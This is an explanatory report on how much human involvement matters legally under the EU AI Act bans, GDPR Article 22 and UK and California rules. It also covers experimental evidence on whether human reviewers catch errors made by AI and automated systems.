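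None of this makes the French system social scoring under the Act, because the treatment must also be unjustified, disproportionate or in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. On these conditions, Cnaf has better arguments than the involvement of its officers. It left nationality, gender, address and how often people log in to their accounts out of the new model. Most of the remaining variables, such as income and benefits received, are directly relevant to what a household is entitled to. Cnaf might also argue that the model is not an AI system, because it is a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula that adds up weighted factors.

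The court may never decide these questions, because the claimants rely on data protection and discrimination law. Ten more organisations joined them in January 2026, and the coalition wants the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice. France's human rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, supported the discrimination complaint in an opinion to the court, according to La Quadrature du Net. Cnaf has since replaced the model it was using when it made the challenged decision, but La Quadrature du Net (2026) and its allies argued in a February brief that the new model still discriminates. They expected a hearing in the spring, but there appears to have been no ruling by early December 2026.

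### What "solely" means in the ban on crime prediction

Article 5(1)(d), the ban on crime prediction, applies only if the prediction is "based solely on" profiling a person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Here "solely" refers to the evidence behind the prediction, whereas in Article 22 of the GDPR it refers to whether a person took a real part in the decision.

Suppose software gives a police officer a list of likely burglars based on people's age, address and type of car. She spends an hour carefully reviewing each name, using only the same three details. She has taken a real part in the assessment, but it still rests solely on a profile. If the software had also used fingerprints from a burgled house, the assessment might have been outside the ban even without human review, although other rules would then restrict what the police could do with it.

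Police cannot avoid the ban by profiling groups instead of individuals. They may build a profile of the typical burglar from past cases, but an AI system that uses it to predict what a particular person will do is profiling that person. Police also cannot avoid the ban by adding a token piece of other evidence. The European Commission requires any additional elements to be "real, substantial and meaningful", because the ban would otherwise be easy to circumvent. It expects these elements to consist mainly of objective, verifiable facts that the police had already established.

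The Future of Privacy Forum infers that providers and deployers will have to document how they reach decisions so that they can justify them later. These records would be especially useful if they showed what the police knew before running the software, as well as what they knew when they acted.

### Why the facts must come first

Under paragraph 206 of the guidelines, the ban's written exception requires a person to assess whether someone is involved in a criminal activity, with the AI system only supporting that assessment. The assessment must *already* be based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to such an activity.

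The European Commission illustrates the right order with the example of a suspected plan for an armed robbery. The police suspect two people because of verifiable evidence, including their conversations in dark-web chat groups about buying weapons. Only then do the police use an AI system, which combines crime predictions for particular places with number-plate records of the suspects' vehicles.

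The European Commission gives the example of a tax authority that runs a predictive tool over every taxpayer's return to find possible criminal offences. The tool relies on traits such as dual nationality, place of birth and number of children, and on inferred information that is difficult to verify. It identifies cases for further investigation, so inspectors would presumably examine each case before anyone was charged. The Commission still thinks the ban will normally apply, because no reasonable suspicion or other fact linked these taxpayers to a crime when the tool selected them.

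In the example about children, people also act after the tool has produced its rating. A police department uses the tool to rate the risk that children and adolescents will commit violent or property offences, based partly on whom they know. A girl may get a high rating because her brother has one. Officers then register the children, monitor them and refer them to youth care services. Although people carry out all of these later steps, the guidelines describe the tool as likely to be illegal.

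The order matters, even though solid proof of fraud is no weaker when inspectors find it by following up a tip from the software. Suppose the tool selects 1,000 taxpayers and the inspectors find fraud by 20 of them. The other 980 had their affairs investigated because of where they were born or how many children they have. The Act's preamble explains the ban by the principle that people should be judged on what they actually do. If facts discovered later were enough, the ban would also achieve very little, since police usually look for evidence before they charge anyone.

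Organisations have easier ways to avoid the bans than adding a human reviewer. The ban on crime prediction covers only criminal offences, so an authority that looks for administrative irregularities in tax returns is outside it, even if its inspectors later come across crimes. But courts can decide for themselves whether an offence is criminal, whatever national law calls it, and the ban on social scoring may still apply. A company that screens customers to protect its own finances is also generally outside the ban on crime prediction, as long as the purpose of the screening is not to predict crime. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that systems used exclusively for national security are outside the whole Act, and that the guidelines do not explain where policing ends and national security begins.

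An authority that meets the exception still has duties. The Act classifies these police systems as high-risk, and the guidelines require the overseers to make sure that any prediction rests on facts linked to a crime.

### Parole, bail and the crowd

In the parole example, a prisoner applies for early release and an AI system assesses his risk. The European Commission considers this lawful if the AI's profile only supports a human assessment of facts about his past offences and his progress towards rehabilitation. These facts existed before anyone ran the software, which seems to be the right order.

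The wording of the exception fits a parole decision less well. It concerns a person's involvement in a criminal activity, but the parole board already knows that the prisoner was involved in one and wants to predict what he will do next. The better argument is that the prediction does not rest *solely* on his profile, because the board also weighs his record and his conduct in prison. That argument depends on how much the board actually uses this other evidence.

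The same difficulty arises with the Commission's example of a judge who consults a risk tool when deciding whether to detain a suspect before trial. The judge must find valid grounds for detention, and the tool is trained on the criminal histories of people in similar cases and on factors such as age group, income and employment. One could test the tool's influence by giving judges files that differ only in the risk rating. If they detained 70% of suspects with a high rating and 30% of the same suspects with a low one, the tool would be doing much more than supporting their decisions. The guidelines do not require such a test.

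A tool that falls outside the ban can still be flawed. The Dutch probation service used a system called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to estimate the risk of reoffending. An investigation found that it misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, used outdated data, breached privacy law and might discriminate. The justice ministry told the service to adjust it or stop using it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

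The crowd example is the hardest to reconcile with the rest of the guidelines. In paragraph 214, the European Commission describes an AI system that profiles and categorises people's actual behaviour, such as reasonably suspicious and dangerous behaviour in a crowd that suggests someone is about to commit a crime. A person makes a "meaningful human assessment" of the classification before anyone acts on it. The Commission places this outside the ban because the human assessment rests on objective, verifiable facts about threatening behaviour.

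But in paragraph 206 the human assessment comes before the software's, and here it comes after. The officer may not have noticed the man before the alert, so she had no assessment for the software to support. She then assesses the alert itself. If that were enough to avoid the ban, the tax authority could make the same argument, since its inspectors also assess what their tool has found.

The crowd example can be defended without the exception. The man's behaviour is something he is doing, unlike his birthplace or the number of his children, so the prediction might not rest solely on his profile or personality. But the legal definition of profiling includes automated analysis of a person's behaviour and movements, which weakens this defence. It is most convincing when the behaviour is an objective fact that anyone could verify, such as a man pulling a knife from his bag, and much less so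 when the software has classified someone as nervous or reacted to a style of walking.

On this reading, the example is lawful because of what the software detects, and the officer's review is an additional safeguard. If a system picked people out of the crowd by their apparent age and ethnic origin, having an officer watch each clip before acting would not make it lawful. A police force that relied on paragraph 214 alone would be taking a risk, because the guidelines do not bind the courts and their own account of the exception suggests the opposite.

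### What a reviewer must be able to check

The guidelines explain "human assessment" by referring to a court judgment about airline passengers. Under an EU directive, states collect passengers' booking data and process it automatically, partly by comparing it with preset criteria, to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The directive requires a person to review every match individually by non-automated means. It also prohibits decisions that harm a passenger's legal position if they are based solely on automated processing. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged the system.

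The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) upheld the directive but interpreted it as limiting the powers it gives to what is strictly necessary, according to the court's press release, CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022). The judgment itself, CJEU's *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), notes that individual review had shown at least five out of six automated matches to be wrong in 2018 and 2019. This is a good argument for human review, since the reviewers found these errors. It also suggests how many people would have suffered if the reviewers had trusted the software.

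The court requires states to give reviewers clear and precise rules for doing this. Reviewers must use objective criteria to establish whether a match concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and must check that the automated processing does not discriminate. If the reviewer's result differs from the software's, the authorities must give preference to the reviewer's.

The court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their assessment criteria, or the weight of each criterion, without human intervention or review. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the judgment, quotes the court's two reasons. Such a system is incompatible with the requirement to set the criteria in advance, because it may stop applying the criteria that people approved. The opacity of AI may also make it impossible to understand why the program produced a match,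 which would deprive passengers of their right to an effective remedy.

Opacity also makes the review itself ineffective. Suppose a program flags a passenger under three fixed criteria: she paid in cash, booked an hour before departure and travelled without luggage. The reviewer can check each of them. If he finds that she was flying to her father's funeral, and that the airline had recorded a card payment as cash, he has good reason to discard the match. Suppose instead that an opaque system gives her a risk score of 0.93 and no reasons. The reviewer has nothing specific to verify. He can investigate her from scratch, which takes far longer, or guess whether the score reflects information he lacks. If he lets the match stand, neither she nor a judge can find out what she would have to disprove.

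The ruling concerns passenger data and relies partly on the wording of that directive, so it does not forbid machine learning in all police work. A model that people train, test and then leave unchanged might avoid the objection to shifting criteria, but it would still be opaque if nobody could explain its matches. Cnaf's new model is less open to that second objection, because Cnaf has published its source code and weights and an officer can work out why a household ranks high.

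The judgment would give police only weak support for arguing that human review can come after the software's assessment. The court did accept passenger screening that starts with software, but it was interpreting a directive that requires such screening, two years before the AI Act existed. The European Commission cites the case only as possibly relevant to what a human assessment involves, and the word "already" in the Act's exception still applies.

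The judgment does help to distinguish good crowd monitoring from bad. An officer who receives an alert about a man with a knife can look at the video and see whether he is holding one. If the software has flagged him because of a pattern in his movements that nobody can describe, she cannot tell from the video whether the alert was right.

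## How much human involvement stops a decision from being automated?

Article 22 of the GDPR bans delegating certain decisions to machines, so human review can take a decision outside the article's scope, but only if the reviewer plays a real part in it. The article sets no minimum review time or share of outputs that must be overturned. Regulators and courts ask whether the reviewer had the authority, competence and information to reach a different result, and whether she used them. Newer laws in Britain and California spell out versions of this test, with different thresholds.

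### A prohibition with exceptions

Article 22 covers only automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a mortgage. It does not cover a film recommendation made without human involvement, because the effect is too minor.

Article 22 protects people whether or not they invoke it. Because it gives people a "right" not to be subject to such decisions, it could be read as protecting only those who object, which would let a lender automate all its refusals until a customer complained. The EU's data protection authorities rejected this reading in joint guidelines in 2018, and the EU's Court of Justice did so in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. The lawyers Boardman and Lölfing explain in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* that the court treats Article 22 as a prohibition that applies unless the organisation can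 rely on an exception.

There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let people ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

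Human intervention after a complaint does not take a decision outside Article 22. If a loan officer reviews a refusal only after the applicant complains, the refusal was still automated, and the bank needs one of the article's exceptions even if the review is fair.

### What the reviewer must be able to do

Regulators still use the test in the 2018 guidelines, under which an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. If she routinely applies the software's results without actually influencing the outcome, the decision is still solely automated.

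Suppose a bank's software recommends refusing a loan to a plumber, and a loan officer has to confirm the refusal. She lacks authority if the bank lets her overrule the software's approvals but not its refusals. She lacks competence if nobody has taught her what the software's score measures. If her screen shows the score but not the plumber's accounts, she can't consider all the relevant data. Even with everything she needs, she has no influence on the result if she confirms every refusal out of habit.

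The guidelines do not mention a minimum review time, but time limits what a reviewer can consider. An officer who must confirm 300 refusals in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each if they take no breaks. That might be enough to notice that the software has confused two people with the same name, but it is hardly enough to read a year of bank statements.

The share of recommendations that a reviewer overturns is useful evidence of her involvement only if one knows how accurate the software is. If it is right 98% of the time, a perfect reviewer would overturn 2% of its recommendations, so a low rate alone proves little. A reviewer who has overturned none of 5,000 recommendations is harder to defend, because a perfect reviewer would have overturned about 100.

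The bank has to produce this evidence because the GDPR requires organisations to be able to show that they comply. Under the guidelines, an organisation should also record in its risk assessment how much people are involved in a decision and at what stage. Logs of how long reviewers spent, which documents they opened and what they changed are better evidence of what they did than a written procedure, which describes what they ought to do.

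### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), it had given a lender information about a woman, whom the court calls OQ, and the lender refused her a loan. Each organisation could say that the other was responsible for the decision.

OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose her data and erase some of it. SCHUFA gave her data but would not explain how it had calculated her score, because it regarded the method as a trade secret. The data protection authority of the German state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether SCHUFA's scoring was itself an automated decision under Article 22.

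SCHUFA argued that it only prepared decisions and that the lender made them. The lender could have argued that its own staff refused the loan. If both arguments had succeeded, nobody would have counted as making an automated decision, even though a machine had largely determined the outcome.

The Court of Justice considered each condition of Article 22 in turn. First, it read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a credit score. Second, SCHUFA produced the score solely by automated means. Third, the score had a significant effect, because the Wiesbaden court had found that lenders rely heavily on it and refuse applicants with low scores in nearly all cases. The Court of Justice concluded that calculating the score is an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person.

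In that ruling, "solely" describes how SCHUFA made the score, and "draws strongly" describes how the lender used it. Having a loan officer at the lender is therefore not enough to stop the decision from being automated. If she refuses almost everyone with a low score, that is evidence that the lender draws strongly on it.

The court also wanted to close a gap in people's right to meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision. The lender probably could not have explained the score, because it did not know how SCHUFA calculated it, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain if it had taken no decision. In 2025 the court ruled on a case about another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing about ten euros a month. It held that the explanation must let people understand which of their data the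 agency used and how, and that handing over a formula isn't enough.

Boardman and Lölfing think that commentators have read too much into SCHUFA. They call the court's factual premise questionable because, in their experience, lenders' contracts with credit agencies usually require them not to base a decision on the score alone. They also argue that a score falls outside the ruling if lenders give significant weight to other factors, which seems right. Their argument about contracts is weaker, because a contract shows what lenders promised, not how they behave. The court also took its facts from the Wiesbaden court, as it normally does in such cases, and did not find that every lender relies on every score.

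Boardman and Lölfing are more convincing when they say that the judgment is difficult to apply. Suppose two lenders buy the same score from a credit agency for the same 100 applicants, all rated poor risks. One lender refuses 97 of them, while the other reads the applicants' accounts and lends to 45. The agency has made the same calculation both times, but it has probably taken an automated decision only when it sold to the first lender, and it may not know which lender relies so heavily on the score. It would learn more by asking its customers how many applicants they refuse at each score level than by adding another clause to the contract.

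### Where courts and regulators have drawn the line

The best-known dispute about nominal review involves four Uber drivers who lost their accounts after the company's software flagged suspected fraud. They argued that a machine had in effect dismissed them. In 2021 the Amsterdam district court ruled for Uber, which had explained that a specialist team investigates what the software flags and that two employees must agree before the company deactivates a driver.

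In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that nobody had heard the drivers' side, and that Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the automated outcome. Requiring two people to agree adds little protection if neither knows more about the driver than the software does. A driver whom the software flags for taking false trips may have an innocent explanation, such as a passenger who kept cancelling, and the easiest way to find out is to ask him.

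Uber knew what the reviewers had seen and done, so the appeal court counted its failure to show this against it, without needing proof that the reviewers were idle. This is a sensible way to divide the burden of proof, because drivers cannot observe the team that deactivates them.

In separate cases, drivers for Uber and for Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, asked how the companies' systems affected their work. Some of the systems' decisions involved no person. Ola's software, for example, deducted money from drivers' earnings for trips it classified as invalid. The appeal court ordered both companies to disclose specified personal data and meaningful information about certain automated decision-making systems. Such access may be a worker's only way to find out whether anyone reviewed his case.

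Austrian courts have also disagreed about whether leaving the final decision to a human is enough to stop it from being automated. Austria's public employment service planned to use software that sorted jobseekers by their chances of finding work, so that it could direct support to the middle group. Counsellors could correct the result. The data protection authority stopped the plan in 2020, but a federal court lifted the ban later that year because counsellors would take the final decision. In December 2023, two weeks after SCHUFA, Austria's supreme administrative court overturned that ruling. It considered how far the software's result would guide the counsellors in practice, which could not be determined from their formal power to depart from it.

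Speed can also be evidence that a decision was automated. In 2025 the Austrian authority ruled against automated decision-making in a case about KSV1870, a credit agency, after a company had refused someone a contract within about a minute. A minute does not strictly rule out human review, but an employee would have had to be waiting for the application and could not have considered much beyond the score.

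In a Hamburg case from the same year, nobody claimed that a person had made the decisions. A financial company's software refused credit cards to several customers with good credit ratings, and the company did not adequately explain the refusals when the customers asked for reasons. The city's data protection authority fined the company 492,000 euros for failing to inform them, not for using software to decide. A company can lawfully automate a refusal if an exception applies, but it must then be able to explain the refusal.

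In both the Uber and employment service cases, the first court relied on a description of the procedure, while the higher court asked what reviewers contributed to the result. The higher courts' approach fits the 2018 guidelines better. It also makes the human-in-the-loop defence harder to mount, because an organisation has to collect evidence about its reviewers before anyone sues.

### British and Californian wording

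The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten this part of it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying that definition must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can also specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, when human involvement does or doesn't count as meaningful.

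California's privacy agency took a different route in the regulations it adopted in 2025 on automated decision-making technology. They define this as technology that processes personal information and replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, which it does if a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. For human involvement to count, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. Businesses that use such technology for significant decisions, for example about loans, housing, jobs or health care, must comply from 1 January 2027.

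| Rule | When the human part is too small | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | The decision rests solely on automated processing; regulators look for authority, competence, all relevant data and actual influence | The decision is prohibited unless a contract, a law or explicit consent allows it |
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | There is no meaningful human involvement; the extent of profiling must be considered | The decision is usually allowed with safeguards, but narrow conditions apply if it uses sensitive data |
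| California: regulations on automated decision-making technology | No reviewer understands the output, analyses it with other relevant information and has authority to change the result | The business must give notice, explain the decision on request and, with exceptions, let people opt out |

The three rules could treat the same loan officer differently. Suppose she understands the credit score, reads each file, has full authority, and still refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with a low score. In California, the lender has a good argument that its decisions involve a human, because the definition depends on what she knows, does and may do, not on how often she departs from the score. In the EU, the credit agency that sold the score may itself have made an automated decision, because the lender seems to draw strongly on the score. In the UK, the heavy use of profiling counts against the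 lender but is not decisive. UK courts may consider SCHUFA, but it does not bind them because the Court of Justice decided it after Brexit.

Earlier drafts of California's rule also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, for example by producing a score that a person uses as a key factor. New York City's hiring law uses a similar idea. The California agency dropped this wording in 2025 after businesses objected. The final rule is easier to apply, because a business can tell whether it is covered without estimating how much a score influenced anyone. But it leaves out many cases in which the software matters most, including those where a conscientious reviewer trusts it too much.

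Human review also makes less legal difference for a British lender than for one in the EU. A British lender that uses no sensitive data can normally let software refuse a loan without meeting one of the three exceptions in EU law. It must tell applicants about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The lender would avoid those duties if it proved that a loan officer was meaningfully involved, but the decision would usually be lawful even without the officer. California's rules are similar, and a business there can often avoid offering an opt-out by letting people appeal to a human reviewer who has authority to overturn the decision.

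### Tasks reserved to a professional

Some laws go further and specify who the human must be. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, health insurers and health plans may not let software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues, may determine medical necessity. That person must consider the recommendation of the patient's own doctor and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

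This test is more precise than "authority and competence". A dermatologist who signs refusals of heart surgery is a licensed physician, but she would probably fail the test because she isn't competent to evaluate that surgery. A cardiologist who never opened the patient's records would fail it too. But the law sets no minimum time for a review, so a patient who suspects the cardiologist merely clicked a button still has to find evidence of how the insurer works.

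SB 1120 also treats errors unequally. Its ban lists denials, delays and modifications of care but not approvals, although the next sentence requires a professional to make every determination of medical necessity, which could be read to include approvals. This unequal treatment is reasonable because a patient who gets the treatment her doctor recommended has little reason to object that software approved it.

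Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, combines a ban on delegation with bans on practices. It reserves therapy to licensed professionals. A therapist may use AI for administrative work and some supporting tasks, as long as she remains fully responsible for it. AI may not make independent therapeutic decisions, and it may generate a treatment plan only if she reviews and approves the plan.

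The therapist may not let AI communicate therapeutically with clients or use it to detect their emotions or mental states, even if she reviews its output. Suppose an app drafts a plan for treating a man's insomnia and also rates how depressed he sounds. She can make the plan lawful by reading it critically and approving it, but the rating is still prohibited even if she listens to the whole recording and agrees with it. The call centre's manager is in a similar position under the AI Act.

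A company can't avoid the Illinois law by employing a therapist to read its chatbot's conversations afterwards, because the chatbot would already have conducted the therapy, which the law allows only therapists to do. The law doesn't cover religious counselling, peer support, or self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy, so a company might try to describe its chatbot as one of these. Each violation can cost up to $10,000.

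### The proposed change to Article 22

The European Commission wants to relax Article 22 of the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus. The part of that package that delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties became law in July 2026, but the GDPR amendments are still under negotiation.

One of two changes in the Commission's proposal of November 2025 would reword the article to allow automated decisions under certain conditions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to such decisions. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a position paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as moving away from a general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, also objected to the change. The conditions would stay much the same, so the new wording might matter less than its critics fear, although courts could become more willing to interpret the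 conditions generously.

The second change would have a clearer practical effect. At present, an organisation that relies on the contract exception must show that an automated decision is *necessary*, which is hard to do if a person could have decided just as effectively. In an example from the 2018 guidelines, an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may need software to remove the irrelevant ones. An employer with forty applications could not make that argument. Under the proposal, the fact that a person could also make the decision would no longer rule out automating it.

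In a study for the European Trade Union Institute, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposal to past disputes. Turki reports that they think it would have strengthened Uber's position, because Uber could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers even if its staff could have made the decisions instead. Uber would then have depended less on proving that its reviewers were meaningfully involved.

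The change would thus weaken the ban, but it would also reduce the incentive to fake human review, because an organisation that may lawfully say its software made the decision has less reason to pay someone to click "approve". People would still have the right to ask for human intervention afterwards. Whether they would be better off depends on how many of them ask, and on whether the people who now review decisions beforehand do anything useful.

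The Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, first seemed to reject the idea. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a compromise text from February 2026 because it appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. But a softer version seems to have returned by the summer. A recital in the draft of 22 June, the Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), again describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to automated decisions. It also includes the Commission's point that a decision may be automated even if a human could make it. This version would keep the form of the prohibition but make the contract exception easier to use.

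The governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Rudl expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Parliament and the Council can negotiate a final text only after that. White's summary of the agreement, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, concentrates on personal data, AI training and cookies and does not mention Article 22, so we cannot safely assume that the June wording is final. The present Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment apply in full until a new law takes effect.

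The same package could make nominal review harder to expose. The Commission proposed letting organisations refuse requests for personal data if people abuse the right of access for purposes other than data protection. Turki gives the example of a worker collecting evidence for an employment dispute, which is close to what the Uber and Ola drivers did. The Council's June draft appears narrower, and would require the organisation to show that the request was made with abusive intent. Limits on access may matter more than the wording of Article 22 to a driver who wants to know whether anyone read his file.

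### What real involvement leaves untouched

Suppose an organisation passes the strictest of these tests because its reviewers are competent, have enough time, read everything and often overrule the software. Article 22 then no longer applies to its decisions, but the rest of the law still does.

Even when a person takes the decision, Article 6 of the GDPR requires the organisation to have a legal basis for every use of personal data. In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that an automated decision needs both this basis and an exception under Article 22. Removing the automation removes only the need for the exception. The Hungarian authority fined Budapest Bank even though its employees chose which customers to ring back.

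On the same day as the SCHUFA judgment, the court also ruled on how long the credit agency could keep insolvency records. Germany's public register deletes these records after six months, but SCHUFA kept its own copy for three years. The court held that SCHUFA's interest could not justify keeping the information for longer than the public register did. Suppose a loan officer finds a two-year-old insolvency in an applicant's file, weighs it fairly against his present income, and refuses the loan. She has made a real decision, but the agency had no right to keep the entry she weighed. SCHUFA had followed an industry code of conduct approved by a regulator, but the court held that a code cannot make unlawful processing lawful.

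Discrimination law applies to human decisions as well as automated ones. If recruitment software ranks women lower and a manager reads every application but still follows much of the ranking, the employer can be liable despite her review, and she could add a bias of her own. California's civil rights regulations on employment, in force since October 2025, explicitly cover systems that only *facilitate* a human decision. An employer there could have human review good enough to avoid the state's privacy rules on automated decisions and still be liable for discrimination caused by the same software.

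The AI Act's ban on reading workers' emotions applies to the call centre even if its manager reviews the alerts thoughtfully enough to take the decisions outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

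## Do human reviewers catch the errors of AI systems?

Reviewers catch some errors but rarely all of them, and they add errors of their own. In recent experiments, professionals followed biased software as readily as fair software, and doctors gave up correct answers when an AI system offered wrong ones with plausible sources. But people working with AI have sometimes done better than people alone, most clearly in breast screening. An employer who says a manager's check reduces harm therefore needs evidence about that manager and that software.

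Much of the scepticism goes back to Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee such software. Green concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, and that the policies make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty software. He proposed that agencies should have to show that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. His survey predates ChatGPT, but newer experiments with better designs have also tested whether people can do what such policies expect.

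### Overseeing fair and biased software

One of the largest experiments comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. They added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, and decided how much of a small loan to pay back. The researchers then trained software to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, while a "fair" version left out gender and nationality. Each professional then chose between two applicants twelve times, and earned more if the chosen applicants did well. About a third saw recommendations from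 the fair software, a third saw recommendations from the generic software, and a third saw none.

The researchers told the professionals which version they had, and warned those with the generic version that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. This did not change how much they relied on the software. Even when the software's recommendation for one applicant was as strong as possible, professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They also rated the two versions as equally fair.

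This weak influence was enough to change who was chosen. The generic software favoured men and Germans, and professionals who used it chose fewer Italians than those who worked without software. The software's effect on women is less clear. Professionals without software slightly favoured women. The report's summary says the generic software introduced a bias against women, but the detailed analysis mostly describes a smaller advantage for them, with a bias against them only among male professionals.

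The professionals often overruled the software, but not to correct its bias. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, describes this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. Professionals overruled the fair software partly to choose the kind of applicant they already preferred. A high rate of overruling can therefore reflect prejudice as well as careful review.

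Overruling the software also seems to have cost them money. The people they hired solved about 60 sums on average, while those the generic software recommended would have solved 65. But the researchers did not test the software on a separate group of applicants, so this comparison may exaggerate how good its advice was.

The experiment's artificial design limits what it shows about the human-in-the-loop defence. The professionals chose whom to hire for adding up numbers, using only six facts about each candidate. They also had no duty to prevent discrimination, and the payment rewarded them only for picking good performers. An overseer with clear instructions might do better. In interviews afterwards, thirteen participants generally put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the software. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission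 unit behind the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that conclusion at least for overseers who only get a warning.

The experiment also exposes a gap in the AI Act. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, although overseers are probably subject to others. Warning the professionals against trusting the software too much would not have addressed their main problem, and might have led them to overrule the fair version even more.

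### Doctors who get wrong advice

Automation bias shows up more clearly when the advice comes from a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes, with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training in using such models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Half received the model's normal advice, and the other half received advice in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

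*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors given normal advice from a language model scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, while doctors given advice with errors planted in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. That is an average over all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, scores in those cases fell by about 28 points. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger still.

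The trial had no group that worked without AI, so the result does not prove that the doctors would have done better without it. Part of the difference may come from losing good advice rather than from following bad advice. For example, a doctor who missed a rare disease after a wrong suggestion might also have missed it on her own.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) separates these two effects by having doctors answer first. In the study, 46 doctors each answered 16 questions about skin diseases. They answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

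In 48 cases the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. The doctors kept their own answer in 31 of them, but this depended heavily on whether the sources seemed to support the AI's wrong answer. They kept their own in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did.

Citations helped the doctors accept good advice, but they also made the AI's mistakes more convincing. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the sources at random, so the questions with misleading sources may have been harder. Still, the pattern is worrying for anyone who relies on reviewers, because adding citations is a common way to make AI output easier to check.

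*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial that found much less harm. Pathologists examined samples with and without AI, and only 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%) showed a drop in accuracy after they used it. One reason is that the AI was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264 observations, so the pathologists had few chances to be misled. In 12 of those 120 (10%), their use of the wrong answer met the trial's strict definition of harm. A low overall rate of harm can therefore reflect accurate software more than vigilant reviewers, so judging the reviewers requires counting only the cases in which the software was wrong.

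### How many errors survive review

The number of wrong results that get past a reviewer depends on how many results the software produces, what share of them are wrong, and what share of the wrong ones the reviewer catches.

*surviving errors = results × error rate × (1 − detection rate)*

Suppose an insurer's software recommends refusing 10,000 claims a month, and 800 of these recommendations (8%) are wrong. A doctor who spends one minute reviewing each of the 10,000 needs 167 hours a month, about a full-time job. If she catches 60% of the errors, she corrects 480 and approves the other 320.

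The insurer could truthfully say that its reviewer corrects 480 mistakes a month. If she also wrongly overturns 2% of the 9,200 correct refusals, its records will show 664 overturned refusals, or 6.6% of the total. An auditor who knew that 8% of the refusals were wrong might think that she had found nearly all of them.

The next table varies the time she spends on each case. Its detection rates are also invented, on the assumption that she notices more when she reads more.

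| Time per case | Hours of review a month | Wrong refusals she catches | Wrong refusals that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 3 | 0% | 800 |
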